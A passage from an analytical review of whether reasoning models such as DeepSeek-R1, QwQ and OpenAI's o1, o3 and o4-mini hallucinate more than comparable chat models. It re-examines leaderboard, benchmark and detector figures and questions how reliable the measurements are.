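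HHEM was therefore right in 47 of the 50 cases in which it flagged a summary, provided that benign additions count as hallucinations. Its 18 misses were the bigger problem, and the same arithmetic, done for each model, puts 12 to 15 of them in V3's summaries. HHEM must have flagged R1's summary in 40 to 46 of the pairs and V3's in the other 4 to 10, a difference of 30 to 42, compared with 27 for the annotators. HHEM thus exaggerated the gap, but only moderately. If the sample is representative of the documents on which HHEM separated the models, the gap on those documents would shrink from 10.4 points to somewhere between 7 and 9 by the annotators' strict count.

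The ranking of the detectors reverses if benign additions count as acceptable. By that standard, the annotators found fault with only 13 of R1's 50 summaries, so a detector that passed every summary would agree with them on 37, or 74%. HHEM flagged at least 40 of the summaries, so at least 27 of its flags would be mistakes and it would agree with the annotators on at most 46%. Vectara concluded that HHEM's skill at catching benign hallucinations is a reason to prefer it to an LLM judge, but this holds only for users who want them caught.

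Vectara supported its conclusion by measuring how much each word in three of R1's summaries affected HHEM's score. In the summary about *Rio*, the word "animated" had the largest effect. This is reasonable evidence that HHEM was responding to the addition rather than a quirk of R1's style, although Vectara chose the three examples.

A smaller doubt is that the judges' figures of 17%, 63% and 67% can't come from one judge giving one verdict on each of the 50 summaries, because each verdict would be worth two percentage points. Vectara may have averaged several judges or several runs, but it doesn't name the model behind these figures.

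### Larger tests of detector error

FaithBench offers more human labels. Tamber and colleagues describe it as 750 summaries, written by ten language models from 75 articles on Vectara's leaderboard. It uses the articles on which detectors, including HHEM and GPT-based judges, disagreed most. Annotators labelled each hallucination as unwanted, benign or questionable. None of the ten models is a reasoning model.

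On this deliberately difficult material, the open version of HHEM reached a balanced accuracy of 52.6%, barely better than guessing. GPT-4o with a FACTS prompt reached 65.9%, and OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini did best, at 68.8%. HHEM's accuracy rose to 66.7% when another model first split each summary into separate claims. Tamber and colleagues warn that HHEM may have scored lower because it was used to help select the articles.

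Those scores can't resolve the dispute over R1, because Tamber and colleagues tested only how well detectors separate clearly bad summaries from clean ones. They left out benign and questionable summaries, and most of R1's excess over V3 is in the category they removed. The labels do show how unusual R1's errors were. In FaithBench, 396 summaries have an unwanted hallucination as their main label and 84 have a benign one, while among R1's annotated summaries, benign cases outnumbered the others by 33 to 13. The proportions are nearly opposite, though the comparison is rough because the two samples differ in their articles and labelling rules.

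Tamber and colleagues then built a better judge, called FaithJudge. To grade a summary, it shows a language model other summaries of the same article, along with the annotators' labels, the passages they marked and their reasons. The judge can then detect errors that a person has already found in similar summaries. With o3-mini as the judge and the nine other summaries as examples, FaithJudge reached a balanced accuracy of 84% on FaithBench. The method needs human labels for every article in the test, so it can't be applied to new documents until people have labeled summaries of them.

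FaithJudge is much less reliable on benign cases. This is how it judged the 750 summaries:

| Human label | Summaries | Flagged by FaithJudge | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unwanted | 396 | 322 | 81% |
| Questionable | 67 | 38 | 57% |
| Benign | 84 | 34 | 40% |
| Consistent | 203 | 27 | 13% |

When Tamber and colleagues gave the detector "benign" as a third option, it recognized only 10 of the 84 benign summaries and called 51 of them consistent. Even with a labelled example of the same mistake, the detector couldn't reliably tell whether a reader would mind it, so it isn't surprising that HHEM and the plain judges disagree over R1.

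A classifier can make enough errors to change the order of the models it ranks, and human labels show that this happened on Vectara's HHEM leaderboard. Tamber and colleagues found that, of the 45 pairs formed by ten models, the leaderboard orders 16 opposite to the human annotations, while FaithJudge reverses 6. A random order would reverse about 22. The leaderboard is therefore only modestly better than chance at ordering these models by how often they hallucinate on these articles.

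That is a serious problem for anyone choosing between a model with a rate of 2% and one with 4%, but it is less serious for R1. Eight of the ten FaithBench models have leaderboard rates between 1.5% and 5.4%, where a few wrong verdicts can change the ranking. R1 and QwQ-32B-Preview are about ten points above that range. Random errors across models couldn't produce gaps that large, but an error tied to one model's habits could, and HHEM's strict treatment of R1's additions is a plausible example.

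### The length of the summaries

A longer summary contains more claims, and one unsupported claim is enough to fail it. The leaderboard lists the average length of each model's summaries, which Vectara provides for context and doesn't use in the rate:

| Model | Average words | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 88.2 | 3.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 77.1 | 14.3% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 67.9 | 3.0% |
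| QwQ-32B-Preview | 201.5 | 16.1% |

R1's summaries are shorter than V3's, so length can't have inflated R1's hallucination rate. But QwQ-32B-Preview wrote almost three times as many words as the chat model. Its average is the highest on the leaderboard, followed by 140.8 words for Microsoft's WizardLM-2-8x22B.

A rough estimate of the effect of length assumes that every word carries the same small risk of introducing an unsupported claim. A model that fails a share *r* of its summaries at an average length *L* would then fail 1 − (1 − *r*)^(*M*/*L*) of them at length *M*. If the Qwen chat model's summaries were as long as QwQ's, it would fail 1 − 0.97^2.97, or 8.6%, of them. Length would account for 5.6 points of the 13.1-point gap and leave 7.5 unexplained. The same rule predicts that DeepSeek V3 would fail 3.4% of the time at R1's length, which slightly widens the gap between V3 and R1.

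The assumption that every word carries equal risk is crude. The median source has about 217 words, so a model that writes 200 has often stopped condensing. Its additional words are safe if it copies the source, but riskier than the first 68 if it comments or elaborates. Length and failure rate are also only loosely related among other models on the leaderboard. OpenAI's o1-preview averaged 119.3 words and failed 3.3% of the time, while Google's much older Flan-T5-large averaged 20.9 words and failed 18.3%.

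A few very long outputs could also account for QwQ's average of about 201 words. The average would be the same if nine in ten of its outputs were as long as the chat model's and the tenth ran to 1,400 words. Long, repetitive outputs are a known risk at temperature 0, the setting Vectara used.

### Did Vectara score QwQ's reasoning?

The excess length may mean that HHEM scored some of QwQ's thinking text. Thinking text contains remarks about the task, doubts and discarded ideas. The news article being summarized doesn't support these, so an output could fail even if it ended with a summary with no errors.

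We can be fairly confident that Vectara didn't count R1's thinking text as part of its summaries. Vectara called R1 through DeepSeek's own service, and when it later experimented with the thinking text, it handled that text separately from the summary. R1's summaries were also too short to include long reasoning, averaging 77 words, fewer than V3's.

Vectara ran QwQ-32B-Preview from its published weights, so it had to separate the model's reasoning from its answer. Vectara says that it switched thinking off for the Qwen3 family and on for IBM's Granite 3.2, but for QwQ it gives only the location of the weights. The scored text may therefore have included reasoning, and the published summaries could show whether it did. Until someone checks, the 16.1% rate should be treated as a possible overestimate, by an unknown amount, of how often QwQ's finished summaries are unfaithful.

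A second detector gives some indirect help. Vectara's *FaithJudge Hallucinations Benchmark* (2025) covers the same Qwen chat model and QwQ-32B, the successor to the Preview. It uses FaithBench articles and material from RAGTruth, another human-labelled dataset, for three kinds of task: summarizing, answering a question from supplied passages, and describing a local business from structured data. The prompts explicitly ban external knowledge and inference. These are the responses that FaithJudge flagged:

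| Task | Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | QwQ-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries, FaithBench | 26 of 72 (36.1%) | 36 of 72 (50.0%) |
| Summaries, RAGTruth | 20 of 150 (13.3%) | 45 of 150 (30.0%) |
| Answers from passages | 9 of 139 (6.5%) | 9 of 139 (6.5%) |
| Business descriptions | 43 of 150 (28.7%) | 36 of 150 (24.0%) |
| All tasks | 98 of 511 (19.2%) | 126 of 511 (24.7%) |

On the two sets of summaries together, QwQ-32B failed 81 times in 222 and the chat model 46 times. The gap is 15.8 points with a margin of error of about 8, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. On the other two tasks, the models were level or QwQ-32B was slightly ahead, well within the margin of error. Leftover reasoning in the scored text would probably have lowered scores on every task, so it is unlikely to have caused this gap.

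Benign additions are also unlikely to account for the whole gap. FaithJudge flags 40% of benign summaries and 13% of clean ones, so a benign addition raises a clean summary's chance of being flagged by about 27 points. To get 35 more flags this way, QwQ-32B would have needed benign additions in about 129 more of the 222 summaries than the chat model. Those rates come from FaithBench and may differ for RAGTruth, but the required number is implausibly large.

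Part of the successor's gap therefore seems to come from a real increase in unfaithful summaries rather than from HHEM or harmless additions, although Vectara doesn't list the length of these responses. This makes a similar increase in the Preview more plausible but doesn't show how large it is. The same check isn't possible for DeepSeek, because the benchmark includes neither V3 nor the original R1.

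## Do the same pairs differ when they answer factual questions from memory?

When Vectara's models wrote summaries, the facts were in front of them. A question such as "Which musician founded the Red Hot Peppers?" comes with no source text, and the model has to answer from what it learned in training. V3 and R1 share their pretraining data, but they score several points apart on questions of this kind, and which of them is ahead depends on the test:

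| Test | What the score counts | V3 | R1 | R1 minus V3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | Correct answers | 23.8% | 28.5% | +4.7 |
| TriviaQA | Correct answers | 76.8% | 79.0% | +2.2 |
| Chinese SimpleQA | Correct answers | 68.0% | 63.7% | −4.3 |
| TruthfulQA | Truthful answers | 53.0% | 45.2% | −7.8 |
| HalluQA | Truthful answers | 59.1% | 51.1% | −8.0 |
| HaluEval-QA | Correct picks from two answers | 70.6% | 51.8% | −18.8 |

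Yao and colleagues ran SimpleQA and TriviaQA, DeepSeek published the Chinese SimpleQA scores in *DeepSeek-R1*, and Li and Ng ran the last three tests. Chance in the choice of questions doesn't explain the disagreement. The formula applied earlier to Vectara's gaps gives margins of error from about 1 point on TriviaQA, which has 17,944 questions, to 6.5 points on HalluQA, which has 450. All five gaps found by Yao's group and by Li and Ng exceed their margins.

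The tests measure different things. SimpleQA has 4,326 short questions that its creators collected to be hard for GPT-4, and TriviaQA's questions are much easier. Each of TruthfulQA's 817 questions is meant to elicit a popular misconception, and a model scores by not repeating it. Li and Ng scored HalluQA, a Chinese test, in a similar way.

### Three ways of training a reasoning model

Yao and colleagues tested twelve reasoning models, each against a counterpart that answers without long reasoning. A language model, Qwen3-32B, compared every answer with the reference answer. The table gives the share of correct answers, first for the counterpart and then for the reasoning model:

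| Reasoning model | Counterpart | SimpleQA | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Cold-start fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning** | | | |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek-V3 | 23.8 → 28.5 | 76.8 → 79.0 |
| Qwen3-32B, thinking on | Qwen3-32B, thinking off | 5.8 → 6.7 | 61.1 → 65.1 |
| GLM-4-Z1-9B | GLM-4-9B, a chat model | 3.5 → 4.5 | 48.2 → 50.6 |
| GLM-4-Z1-32B | GLM-4-32B-Base | 8.4 → 9.0 | 68.1 → 70.8 |
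| **Reinforcement learning alone** | | | |
| MiMo-7B-RL-Zero | MiMo-7B-Base | 4.9 → 1.8 | 45.4 → 15.5 |
| DeepMath-Zero | Qwen2.5-7B | 5.3 → 5.9 | 54.5 → 34.4 |
| DAPO-Qwen-32B | Qwen2.5-32B | 9.7 → 5.9 | 64.1 → 58.5 |
| **Distillation** | | | |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | Qwen2.5-14B | 5.1 → 5.2 | 64.3 → 58.6 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | Qwen2.5-32B | 9.7 → 7.4 | 64.1 → 63.0 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Llama-3.1-8B | 7.2 → 3.9 | 63.2 → 47.2 |
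| R1-Distill-Llama-70B | Llama-3.3-70B | 21.9 → 16.9 | 74.1 → 75.2 |
| Qwen3-14B | Qwen3-14B-Base | 7.8 → 5.2 | 60.6 → 62.3 |

All four models in the first group gained accuracy on both tests. The models trained by reinforcement learning alone lost accuracy in five of six comparisons, sometimes heavily. The distilled models had mixed results on each test, but each averaged lower across the two tests than its counterpart. Yao and colleagues concluded that cold-start fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning generally reduces hallucination, while either stage alone increases it.

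The gains in the first group are small, apart from R1's. On SimpleQA, the margins of error are about 1.0 point for Qwen3-32B and 1.2 points for GLM-4-Z1-32B, so their gains of 0.9 and 0.6 could be due to chance. The gains on TriviaQA are larger than their margins of error.

A bigger problem is that the groups were compared with different kinds of model. Yao and colleagues compared all eight models in the last two groups with what they list as base models. In the first group, they could do this only for GLM-4-Z1-32B. They compared R1 and GLM-4-Z1-9B with chat models, and Qwen3-32B with itself. If ordinary chat training also lowers factual accuracy, a reasoning model will look better next to a chat model than next to a base model.

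Qwen3's 14B base model answered 7.8% of the SimpleQA questions correctly, more than the larger Qwen3-32B did with thinking on (6.7%) or off (5.8%). Larger models usually know more, so a 32B base model would probably have scored above 7.8%. If so, Qwen3-32B lost accuracy on SimpleQA relative to its base model, as the distilled models did. The evidence that the full training sequence improves factual accuracy over the base model therefore comes from GLM-4-Z1-32B, which improved clearly on one of two tests.

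Yao and colleagues put three worked examples in every prompt, which also helped the base models with the format. Worked examples tend to lower R1's scores, so its lead over V3 might be larger without them.

Yao and colleagues call all these changes in accuracy changes in hallucination, but they don't report how often each model abstained, and neither does DeepSeek for SimpleQA. Their judge could mark an answer as correct, incorrect or not attempted, but they report only the share marked correct. R1 scored 4.7 points higher than V3 on SimpleQA, but it made fewer false statements only if V3's abstention rate was less than 4.7 points above R1's. The losses are also ambiguous, because MiMo-7B-RL-Zero may have invented answers to the questions that its base model got right, or it may have stopped giving usable answers.

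### Loops and mismatched answers

Some of the lost accuracy did come from unusable answers. Yao and colleagues collected wrong answers from one model in each group and had Qwen3-32B look for two faults in them. Flaw repetition means that the thinking text circles around the same mistaken idea in different words, sometimes until the model runs out of space. Think-answer mismatch means that the final answer contradicts the reasoning before it. These are the shares of wrong answers with each fault:

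| Training | Model | Flaw repetition, SimpleQA | Flaw repetition, TriviaQA | Mismatch, SimpleQA | Mismatch, TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cold start, then reinforcement learning | GLM-4-Z1-32B | 5.6% | 5.8% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| Reinforcement learning alone | DeepMath-Zero | 17.8% | 14.7% | 4.6% | 4.3% |
| Distillation | R1-Distill-Qwen | 9.7% | 17.9% | 1.0% | 1.7% |

Yao and colleagues call the distilled model the 32B version in their text but the 7B version in their table, so its row is hard to compare with the accuracy scores.

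When asked what a character in *House of the Dragon* told another about living in fear, DeepMath-Zero kept repeating an invented quotation and never reached an answer. In another example, R1-Distill-Qwen-32B's reasoning concluded, with some doubt, that Freddie Keppard founded the Red Hot Peppers, but its final answer was Fred Hager. Yao and colleagues list Keppard as the correct answer, but Jelly Roll Morton founded the band, so both names were wrong.

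Both examples count the same toward an accuracy score, but they would affect a user very differently. The first model gave no answer, and the second stated a falsehood without mentioning the doubt it had expressed in its reasoning.

Even so, the two faults don't explain most of the errors. DeepMath-Zero answered 65.6% of the TriviaQA questions wrongly, and at most 19% of those failures, or about 12.5% of all questions, had either fault. Its accuracy was 20.1 points below its base model's, so even if every faulty output had replaced a correct answer, more than 7 points of the loss would remain unexplained.

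Forgetting doesn't seem to be the explanation either, if forgetting means that training altered too many of the model's parameters. Yao and colleagues measured the average change per parameter between the base model and the reasoning model. GLM-4-Z1-32B changed nearly 300 times as much as DeepMath-Zero, yet it gained accuracy on TriviaQA while DeepMath-Zero lost 20 points. The comparison is rough because the two models started from different bases.

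### Confidence and calibration

A model whose high-confidence answers are usually right is much safer to use than one that is equally confident in every answer. Yao and colleagues therefore measured calibration on TriviaQA. They asked each model each question ten times, took the most frequent answer, and used the share of runs that gave it as the model's confidence. If nine of the ten runs agree, the confidence is 0.9.

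They summarized the result as an expected calibration error. To compute it, they sorted the questions into groups by confidence, found the difference between the average confidence and the share of correct answers in each group, and averaged the differences, weighted by group size. If a model is 90% confident on a group of questions and gets 70% of them right, the difference for that group is 0.2. A perfectly calibrated model would score 0.

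| Reasoning model | Training | Error of the counterpart | Error of the reasoning model |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4-Z1-32B | Cold start, then reinforcement learning | 0.146 | 0.120 |
| DeepMath-Zero | Reinforcement learning alone | 0.114 | 0.156 |
| Qwen3-14B | Distillation | 0.110 | 0.183 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | Distillation | 0.112 | 0.127 |

Calibration improved for the first model and got worse for the other three, in line with the accuracy results. This is limited evidence of confident fabrication, because a higher calibration error can mean that a model is either too sure or not sure enough. Yao and colleagues also sampled models with different settings for temperature and for how many improbable words to exclude, which affects how often ten answers agree, whatever the model knows.

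Yao and colleagues then tested whether the reasoning models no longer represented their own uncertainty internally or only failed to express it. They trained a small classifier, called a probe, to predict from each model's internal activations at the end of the question whether the model would answer correctly. They reported that the probes became less accurate for models trained by reinforcement learning alone or by distillation, which would mean that those models had lost the information.

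The published figures can't support this. Nine of the ten probe accuracies match the same model's TriviaQA accuracy to the decimal. For example, R1-Distill-Llama-8B answered 47.2% of the questions correctly, and its probe was supposedly right 47.2% of the time. The exception is MiMo-7B-Base, with 53.9% for the probe and 45.4% on TriviaQA.

It is more likely that the paper contains the wrong numbers than that the probes learned nothing. A probe that predicted "correct" for every question would be right exactly as often as the model, but Yao and colleagues tested the probes on a random fifth of the questions, where the two percentages should have differed slightly. The clearest sign of a problem is the 15.5% score for MiMo-7B-RL-Zero's probe, since always predicting "wrong" would have scored about 84.5%.

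### Scores below a coin toss

Li and Ng compared six pairs of chat and reasoning models and report that the reasoning model hallucinated more in every pair on all three tests. R1 did worse than V3 by 8 to 19 points. The later Qwen model, QwQ-32B, did far worse than either, with 23.2% on TruthfulQA, 29.6% on HaluEval-QA and 23.7% on HalluQA. Li and Ng attribute the increase in hallucinations to outcome rewards, support this explanation with a mathematical argument, and use it to motivate a training method that rewards true reasoning steps.

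The HaluEval-QA scores are too low to take at face value. Choosing randomly between two answers would score about 50%, give or take a point or so over 10,000 questions, but QwQ-32B scored 29.6% and one of the distilled models scored 11.6%. The models may systematically prefer the false answers, perhaps because those look more convincing, or many of their outputs may have contained no answer that the scoring procedure could recognize.

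The second possibility is easy to put into numbers. If a model does no worse than a coin on the outputs that can be scored, and the others all count as wrong, then a score of *s* means that at least 1 − 2*s* of the outputs had no recognizable answer:

| Model | HaluEval-QA score | Smallest share of unusable outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct (chat) | 38.4% | 23% |
| Llama3.1-8B-Instruct (chat) | 36.7% | 27% |
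| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 33.5% | 33% |
| QwQ-32B | 29.6% | 41% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 24.8% | 50% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 14.6% | 71% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 11.6% | 77% |

Two chat models are also below 50%, so the problem isn't confined to long reasoning, though it is worst for the distilled models.

Li and Ng's appendix gives reasons to doubt the scoring. Their prompt told models to put the reasoning and the final answer between separate pairs of markers, but Li and Ng don't say how they scored outputs without the markers. The sample answer in the HaluEval-QA prompt is a person's name left over from a different task, so the prompt doesn't specify whether to return a label or the full text of the chosen answer. Li and Ng limited responses to 2,048 tokens in their own training runs and give no separate limit for testing. If the same limit applied in testing, it would have cut off many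 long chains of reasoning before the answer.

The same models' high maths scores would normally be evidence against a problem with answer extraction, because maths answers have to be extracted too. QwQ-32B scored 89.8% on a set of 500 maths problems, and R1-Distill-Qwen-7B scored 92.8%. But some of Li and Ng's maths results can't come from a single run. They report 79.8% for R1 on a competition set of 30 problems, where one run could produce 80.0% but not 79.8%. They may have averaged several runs or taken the numbers from DeepSeek. If they took them from DeepSeek, the maths scores aren't evidence of how they extracted answers.

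The result for R1 itself is less suspect. Li and Ng used R1 through an API, a service that runs the model, and it scored 51.8%, slightly better than chance. If R1 was as good as V3, about 27% of its outputs on this test and about 14% on TruthfulQA and HalluQA must have been unusable. Those shares are high but possible. Li and Ng also ran every model at a temperature of 1.0, although DeepSeek recommends 0.6 for R1. A higher temperature makes a long chain of reasoning more likely to go wrong.

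To find the source of R1's errors, Li and Ng read 200 HaluEval-QA cases in which V3 was right and R1 was wrong. The most common cause was a mistake in the reasoning, followed by correct reasoning with a wrong final answer. In other cases, R1 found the right answer but kept reasoning and changed it to a wrong one. The remaining cases included incomplete outputs and answers that didn't match the reference for other reasons.

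This analysis of the errors is weak evidence on whether R1 makes more mistakes because it reasons. When a model writes out its reasoning and gets the answer wrong, the reasoning will usually contain a wrong step. Li and Ng didn't examine the cases in which R1 was right and V3 wrong, so they can't say how often reasoning corrected an answer.

### What happens when a model says "I don't know"

Yao and colleagues may disagree with Li and Ng partly because their tests treat abstention differently. Yao and colleagues scored "I don't know" the same as a wrong answer on SimpleQA and TriviaQA. On TruthfulQA, it counts as truthful because it asserts nothing false.

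In the invented pair described earlier, the chat model abstained on 40 questions and the reasoning model on 10. The reasoning model gave more correct answers, 40 to 25, but the chat model gave more answers without a falsehood, 65 to 50, when abstentions are included. R1 could likewise score higher than V3 on SimpleQA and lower on TruthfulQA if V3 abstains more often.

Neither research group reports how often the two models abstained. The *FlagEval Findings Report* (2025) does so for later versions of both, R1-0528 and V3-0324. Its authors asked colleagues from various professions to write more than 100 short factual questions from their own specialities, and ran each model four times. The averages are:

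| | Correct | Wrong | Not attempted | Wrong, of those attempted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V3-0324 | 75.0% | 22.4% | 2.6% | 23.0% |
| R1-0528 | 73.7% | 25.0% | 1.3% | 25.3% |

V3-0324 abstained more, but by only 1.3 points, and the scores vary by about 5 points from run to run. These figures show no reliable difference between the models in accuracy or errors. They also suggest that abstention is too rare to explain an eight-point gap. However, the questions are easier than SimpleQA's, so models have less reason to abstain.

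Stronger evidence that the original V3 holds back more than R1 comes from a public benchmark that, like Vectara's, tests faithfulness to a supplied text rather than memory. It asks misleading questions about recent news articles. For 201 of the questions, a person has confirmed that the article contains no answer, so any answer a model gives is made up. In February 2025, R1 made up an answer to 17.3% of these and V3 to 24.3%. Of the 2,612 questions that the articles do answer, R1 failed to respond to 8.0% and V3 to 14.2%.

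R1 was therefore more willing to answer and also less likely to invent something. The 6.2-point difference in willingness is well established, with a margin of error of 1.7 points. The 7.0-point difference in invented answers is slightly smaller than its margin of 7.9, so R1 may be no better than V3 at avoiding them. But it is very unlikely that R1 makes more errors than V3 here to the extent it did on Vectara's leaderboard, even though both tests supply an article and use a temperature of 0. A model summarizing a passage can add true background that nobody asked for, but when the text doesn't answer a question, the model can only make up an answer or admit that there is none.

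The *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025), a study of R1's reasoning, found almost no difference between R1 and V3 in another test with supplied passages, which used 100 questions. With a correct passage, the right answer appeared in 70% of R1's responses and 69% of V3's. With a passage that contained a false answer, both models repeated the false answer 78% of the time. With an irrelevant passage, R1 said it didn't know in 94% of cases and V3 in 93%. Both models usually followed the passage, even when it contradicted what they had learned in training.

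Differences in abstention can't explain all the results. HaluEval-QA has the largest gap, and a model gains nothing there by declining to choose. On the Chinese version of SimpleQA, R1's share of correct answers was 4.3 points lower than V3's, which doesn't fit the idea that R1 attempts more questions than V3. R1 may have refused more questions there, because the last stage of its training included rewards for harmlessness, and a refusal doesn't count as correct. In that case R1 would abstain more than V3 in some subjects and less in others.

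### OpenAI's o1, o3 and o4-mini

The best-known claim that reasoning models hallucinate more is about OpenAI's models. In April 2025, OpenAI released the reasoning models o3 and o4-mini with a safety report called a system card. The report lists hallucination rates on PersonQA, a set of questions about people, of 16% for the older reasoning model o1, 33% for o3 and 48% for o4-mini.

This comparison is between reasoning models, so it can't show how a reasoning model differs from a chat model built on the same base. The o1 system card (OpenAI, 2024) compares reasoning models with chat models, pairing o1 with GPT-4o and o1-mini with GPT-4o-mini. However, OpenAI doesn't name the base model of any of the four, so neither pair is documented as sharing a base.

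OpenAI reports an accuracy and a hallucination rate for each model. For o1 on SimpleQA these are 47% and 44%, which don't add up to 100%, so they appear to be shares of all questions, with the remaining 9% presumably abstentions. The table below combines the figures from both cards with the remainders:

| Model | SimpleQA: correct | Wrong | Remainder | PersonQA: correct | Wrong | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
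| **December 2024** | | | | | | |
| GPT-4o (chat) | 38% | 61% | 1% | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| o1 | 47% | 44% | 9% | 55% | 20% | 25% |
| GPT-4o-mini (chat) | 9% | 90% | 1% | 28% | 52% | 20% |
| o1-mini | 7% | 60% | 33% | 20% | 27% | 53% |
| **April 2025** | | | | | | |
| o1 | 47% | 44% | 9% | 47% | 16% | 37% |
| o3 | 49% | 51% | 0% | 59% | 33% | 8% |
| o4-mini | 20% | 79% | 1% | 36% | 48% | 16% |

In December 2024, o1 and o1-mini had lower hallucination rates on SimpleQA than GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini respectively, the reverse of what Vectara found for DeepSeek. o1 was wrong on 48% of the questions it attempted, compared with 62% for GPT-4o, so its answers were more reliable. o1-mini was wrong on 90% of the questions it attempted, about as often as GPT-4o-mini. Its hallucination rate was 30 points lower almost entirely because it declined a third of the questions.

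OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA* suggested that reasoning models may use their reasoning to recognize when they don't know an answer. But the figures would look the same if OpenAI had trained the o1 models to be more cautious.

o1 also did better than GPT-4o in Li and Ng's tests, by 3.4 points on TruthfulQA, 7.6 on HaluEval-QA and 2.9 on HalluQA. Only the HaluEval-QA gap is larger than its margin of error. Since o1 took the same three tests as R1, the tests don't seem to put every reasoning model at a disadvantage.

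The hallucination rate rose from o1 to o3 partly because o3 answers more often. OpenAI (2025) explains that o3 makes more claims, and so more correct claims as well as more false ones. On PersonQA, the share of questions left unanswered fell from 37% with o1 to 8% with o3. For every 100 questions, o3 gave 12 more correct answers than o1 and 17 more wrong ones. If o3 had been as reliable as o1 on the questions it attempted, its hallucination rate would have been about 23% instead of 33%. The rest of the increase, around 10 points, comes from less reliable answers, perhaps only because the questions that o1 declined were harder.

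o3 and GPT-4o were both wrong on a little over a third of the PersonQA questions they attempted, and o3 was wrong less often than GPT-4o on SimpleQA. OpenAI didn't claim to understand the results and called for more research into their cause.

OpenAI has not released PersonQA, so its results are difficult to examine further. Willison (2025) noted that, as far as he could tell, the company had shared no further details about the test, and he doubted that the change from o1 to o3 deserved dozens of headlines. Scores also vary between versions of the same model. OpenAI reported an accuracy of 55% for o1 in December 2024 and 47% in April 2025, and warns in the later system card that it tested the latest versions of its live models, whose scores may differ from those at launch. An update to o1 thus lowered its accuracy by 8 points, nearly as much as the 9-point gap between o3 and GPT-4o.

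## Does the thinking text cause the errors, or the training?

Post-training gave R1 different weights from V3, and R1 also writes thinking text before every answer. Either difference could explain the unsupported content in its summaries. R1 might add material that isn't in the source while thinking, then repeat it in the answer. Or post-training might have made R1 more likely to add background, however much it reasons. The cause matters in practice because users can often reduce or turn off a model's thinking, but changing a trained habit requires retraining the model.

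### Giving V3 the reasoning that R1 wrote

Vectara tested whether the thinking text was to blame by moving it from one model to the other. For each document, it inserted R1's thinking text into V3's prompt and told V3 to use that reasoning to write a concise summary. In a separate run, it added "Let's think step-by-step" to V3's prompt, so that V3 did its own reasoning. These are the results beside the original rates, with the two combinations that Vectara didn't try:

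| Model that wrote the summary | Thinking text it worked from | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|
| V3 | None | 3.9% |
| V3 | Its own, after the step-by-step instruction | 1.5% |
| V3 | R1's | 3.3% |
| R1 | R1's | 14.3% |
| R1 | None | Not tested |
| R1 | V3's | Not tested |

If R1's thinking text were enough to cause the errors, V3 should have made many of them when it worked from the same text. Instead, its rate barely changed, from 3.9% to 3.3%. Assuming about 1,000 documents, which fits these percentages better than 831, that drop is within its 1.6-point margin of error. The drop to 1.5% is larger than its 1.4-point margin.

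The 10.4-point gap between V3 and R1 can be split into two steps. Giving V3 the thinking text lowers the rate by 0.6 points. Replacing V3 with R1 while keeping the text the same then raises the rate by 11.0 points, plus or minus about 2.4. The models share a base, so their weights differ only because of post-training, which on this accounting explains the whole gap.

How the errors divide between training and thinking text depends on the order of the steps, though. The other order goes from V3 to R1 without thinking text, then to R1 with it, and Vectara didn't run R1 without thinking text. If R1 failed about 14% of its summaries that way, the thinking would make no difference. If it failed about 4%, the extra errors would appear only when R1's own reasoning preceded the summary, and they would come from the combination of training and thinking text. V3's result fits both possibilities.

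V3 also read the thinking text as part of a prompt, whereas R1 generated it and continued from it, so V3 may have treated it as notes to check against the passage. Vectara doesn't report how often additions such as "South Korean" were already in R1's thinking text. Without that, it's unclear whether V3 saw these additions and left them out, or whether R1 added them while writing the summary and V3 had nothing to copy.

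The success of the step-by-step instruction may not carry over to other models or texts. *Understanding LLM Reasoning for Abstractive Summarization* (Yuan and Zhang, 2025) compared eight reasoning strategies and three reasoning models on eight datasets. Explicit reasoning strategies often brought summaries closer to the reference summaries but could make them less faithful to the source. The reasoning models' built-in reasoning tended to make summaries more faithful but less like the references. Giving those models more room to reason didn't reliably improve their summaries, and sometimes made them less consistent with the source.

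### Turning the thinking up or down

Several newer models let the user choose how much they think. A tester can then vary the thinking while the post-training stays the same. Vectara's leaderboard of August 2025 includes three models at more than one setting:

| Model | Setting | Hallucination rate | Average words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | No thinking | 4.4% | 97.8 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Thinking | 4.5% | 99.9 |
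| GPT-5 | Minimal | 4.9% | 83.6 |
| GPT-5 | High | 1.4% | 96.4 |
| o4-mini | Low | 6.8% | 81.6 |
| o4-mini | Default | 4.6% | 82.0 |
| o4-mini | High | 5.1% | 79.2 |

Thinking made no measurable difference to Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. OpenAI's GPT-5 did 3.5 points better at the high setting, with a margin of error of about 1.7 points if Vectara used 831 documents, even though its summaries were longer and so had more room for errors. o4-mini improved by 2.2 points from low to default, about the same as its margin of error, and the small rise in its hallucination rate from default to high could easily be chance. None of the three models shows a rise close to the 10.4 points from V3 to R1, and the only clear change is GPT-5's improvement.

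The choice of model mattered more than the setting. OpenAI's o3-mini at high effort scored 0.8% on the same leaderboard, and o3 scored 6.8%. Both write thinking text before they answer, so its presence can't explain the difference, although OpenAI may also have built them on different base models.

The second detector, FaithJudge, also showed little difference between levels of reasoning effort. In the copy of Vectara's results kept by ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, FaithJudge flagged 91 of o3's 511 responses at medium effort (17.8%) and 95 at high effort (18.6%). The margin of error on that difference is nearly 5 points.

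These comparisons isolate the effect of thinking at the moment of answering, but they don't show how a chat model built on the same base would have behaved. GPT-5 at its minimal setting has still had all of its reasoning training. Its hallucination rate at that setting could be low whether post-training helped, harmed or did nothing.

### Questions with answers a program can check

A hallucination detector for summaries can wrongly flag added information as an error, so a test that needs no judge is useful. Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2026) built one in *HalluWorld*, using small artificial worlds whose complete state a program records. A model reads a description of part of a world and answers a question that has one correct answer. Any answer that contradicts that world's state counts as a hallucination.

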